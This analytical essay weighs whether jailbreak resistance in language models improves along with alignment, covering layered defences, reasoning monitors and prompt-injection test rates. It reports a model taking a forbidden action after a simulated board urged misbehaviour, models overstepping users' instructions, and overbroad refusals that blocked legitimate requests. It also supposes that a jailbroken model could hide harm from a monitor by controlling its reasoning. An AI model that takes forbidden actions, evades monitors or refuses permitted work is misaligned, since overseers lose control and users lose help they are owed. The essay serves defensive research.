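A test of the smaller GPT-6 models adds a little evidence. Agents came across a simulated message board that urged them to misbehave. GPT-6 Sol posted to it in 26% of the runs in which it found the board, and took the forbidden action in 11%. Luna did neither, yet it scored below GPT-6 Sol in four of the five jailbreak categories. This is only one test, but the better-behaved model seems to be less resistant to jailbreaks.

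### The case for a lasting lag

Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can make a program mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. They have proposed many defences, but other researchers have broken most of them. Gleave spent years in this field and doubted that anyone would solve the problem.

Language models are also neural networks that learn from examples, and no set of examples covers every input an attacker could write. Longer context windows add to the difficulty because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the length of the window.

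Davies has seen much the same with language models. His team has spent two years attacking them, and whenever defenders made progress, attackers found more sophisticated methods. In December 2025 he warned that the field was "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated adversaries. Results since then, including AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6, are consistent with his warning.

### Why Gleave changed his mind

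Gleave now thinks that defenders have the advantage, "with the right technologies", on the specific problem of stopping a model from giving detailed help with a harmful project over many turns. His main reason, which he gave in the Cognitive Revolution interview, is that the comparison with image classifiers does not hold.

To get help with a weapon, an attacker needs the model to interpret the harmful request correctly and comply for thousands of tokens, without any monitor of its reasoning or answers detecting the attack. Fooling an image classifier takes only one wrong label. Developers can also make a language model refuse harmless requests that are close to dangerous ones, an option they don't have with a classifier that must label every image.

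Layering defences also helps. Gleave estimates that almost any well-built layer might catch 80% or more of attacks. Three independent layers that each caught 80% would let through 0.2³, or 0.8%. He cautions that real layers overlap a good deal. If the second and third each caught only half of what reached them, 5% would get through. He therefore prefers a handful of strong defences to many weak ones.

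The speed of repair also matters, and developers can retrain a separate classifier quickly. A jailbreak then starts to resemble a newly discovered software flaw, which an attacker can exploit quietly for a while but which developers fix once it is widely used.

Gleave still thinks a persistent expert can break any of these systems. He estimates that breaking the leading developers' models takes weeks, and he doubts that this would stop a government or a rich criminal gang. He and Davies therefore agree on most of the facts. Davies is mainly concerned with whether a dedicated attacker will find a way in, while Gleave puts more weight on how much effort that takes and how long the attacker can keep using it. Even by Gleave's standard, defenders could fall behind attackers while their safeguards improve, because he expects people to work harder to break models as the models become more useful.

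If Gleave could have only one layer of defense, he would choose a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and answers, because it is hard to stop even a jailbroken model from discussing the harm it is about to do. He was talking about models of GPT-5.6's generation, and this part of his argument may already be weakening. Astra has far more control over its written reasoning, and an attacker who gets past its refusals may be able to use that control to hide the harm from the monitor.

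He is also less optimistic about cybersecurity than about biology. Fable 5 once treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology request and switched him to an older model. Few paying customers need to ask about fermentation, but a filter that broad in cybersecurity would block defenders as well as programmers, who bring in much of the revenue. According to Gleave, the people analysing the Hugging Face attack had to use an open-weight model because the closed ones refused to help.

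He changed his mind mostly because of protections around the model: monitors, bans, quick repairs and a willingness to refuse too much. He also lists the model's own alignment, but as one layer among several. His change of view is a strong objection to the idea that defenders must always lose, and it supports the spending view much more than the catch-up view.

### Whether learned refusals count as alignment

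Few people would call a classifier that blocks a model's answers part of the model's alignment. It is less clear whether Astra's refusals count as alignment, because OpenAI trained them into the model.

One argument for counting a model's own jailbreak resistance as part of its alignment is that OpenAI intends its models not to help anyone build a weapon, so a model that helps when someone tells it a clever story is less aligned than one that refuses. On this view, Astra's rise from 59% to 91.5% on cyber jailbreaks is alignment progress. The question of whether resistance has risen with alignment also becomes partly circular, because resistance in the model itself then rises with alignment by definition.

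One reason for doubt is that OpenAI can change which requests Astra refuses. It trained Astra to refuse more kinds of requests when the account looks risky, and it gives vetted security professionals looser settings through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI reports that under the standard settings Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write code that demonstrates a software flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. Much of that difference may come from the filters rather than the model. Still, a refusal rate that depends this heavily on who is asking mostly reflects OpenAI's policy. A defender of the broad definition could reply that a well-aligned assistant should consider who is asking.

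Half of FAR.AI's requests openly stated a harmful purpose, and the other half were technical. If the models refused because they recognised the harm, the openly harmful requests should have been much harder to jailbreak. The models refused nearly all of these when asked plainly, but once a jailbreak was in place, Gleave saw little evidence that the stated purpose made any difference. The refusals seem to have been a habit that the right framing could override, at least in the models that FAR.AI could break.

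Gleave's charitable explanation is that developers don't bother to train models to refuse when users state a harmful intent, because an attacker will leave it out. He doesn't think that excuses developers, since people find it hard to hide their purpose over a long project.

Jailbreaks also exploit a conflict within the usual definition of alignment. When the user and the developer want different things, the model faces the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described. A model that tries harder to please the user may be easier to jailbreak. OpenAI attributes much of its models' misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness and to reading the user's instructions too permissively. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped more than its predecessor and was no better at resisting jailbreaks, as one would expect if the two problems had a common cause, but this is only one case.

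Prompt injection involves no such conflict, because the attacker is working against both the user and the developer. Resisting it therefore more plausibly counts as alignment than resisting jailbreaks does. On one of OpenAI's tests, resistance to prompt injection rose from 69.7% for GPT-5.4 to 91.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over a period when resistance to jailbreaks barely changed. Even within the model itself, then, resistance to one kind of attack can improve without a similar improvement in resistance to another.

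A developer could separate the explanations by training one copy of a model only to resist jailbreaks and another only to behave well when nobody is attacking it, then testing both copies on both behaviours. If each kind of training improved the behaviour it didn't target, that would support the catch-up view. OpenAI's published comparisons are between finished models that had both kinds of training.

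Until someone runs it, the answer depends on whether learned refusals count as alignment. If they do, OpenAI's own tests show no improvement in this part of alignment from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 and a large gain with Astra. If they don't, Astra's refusals are, like the classifiers, protection that OpenAI added, and the only evidence that alignment contributed is that two improvements arrived in the same release.
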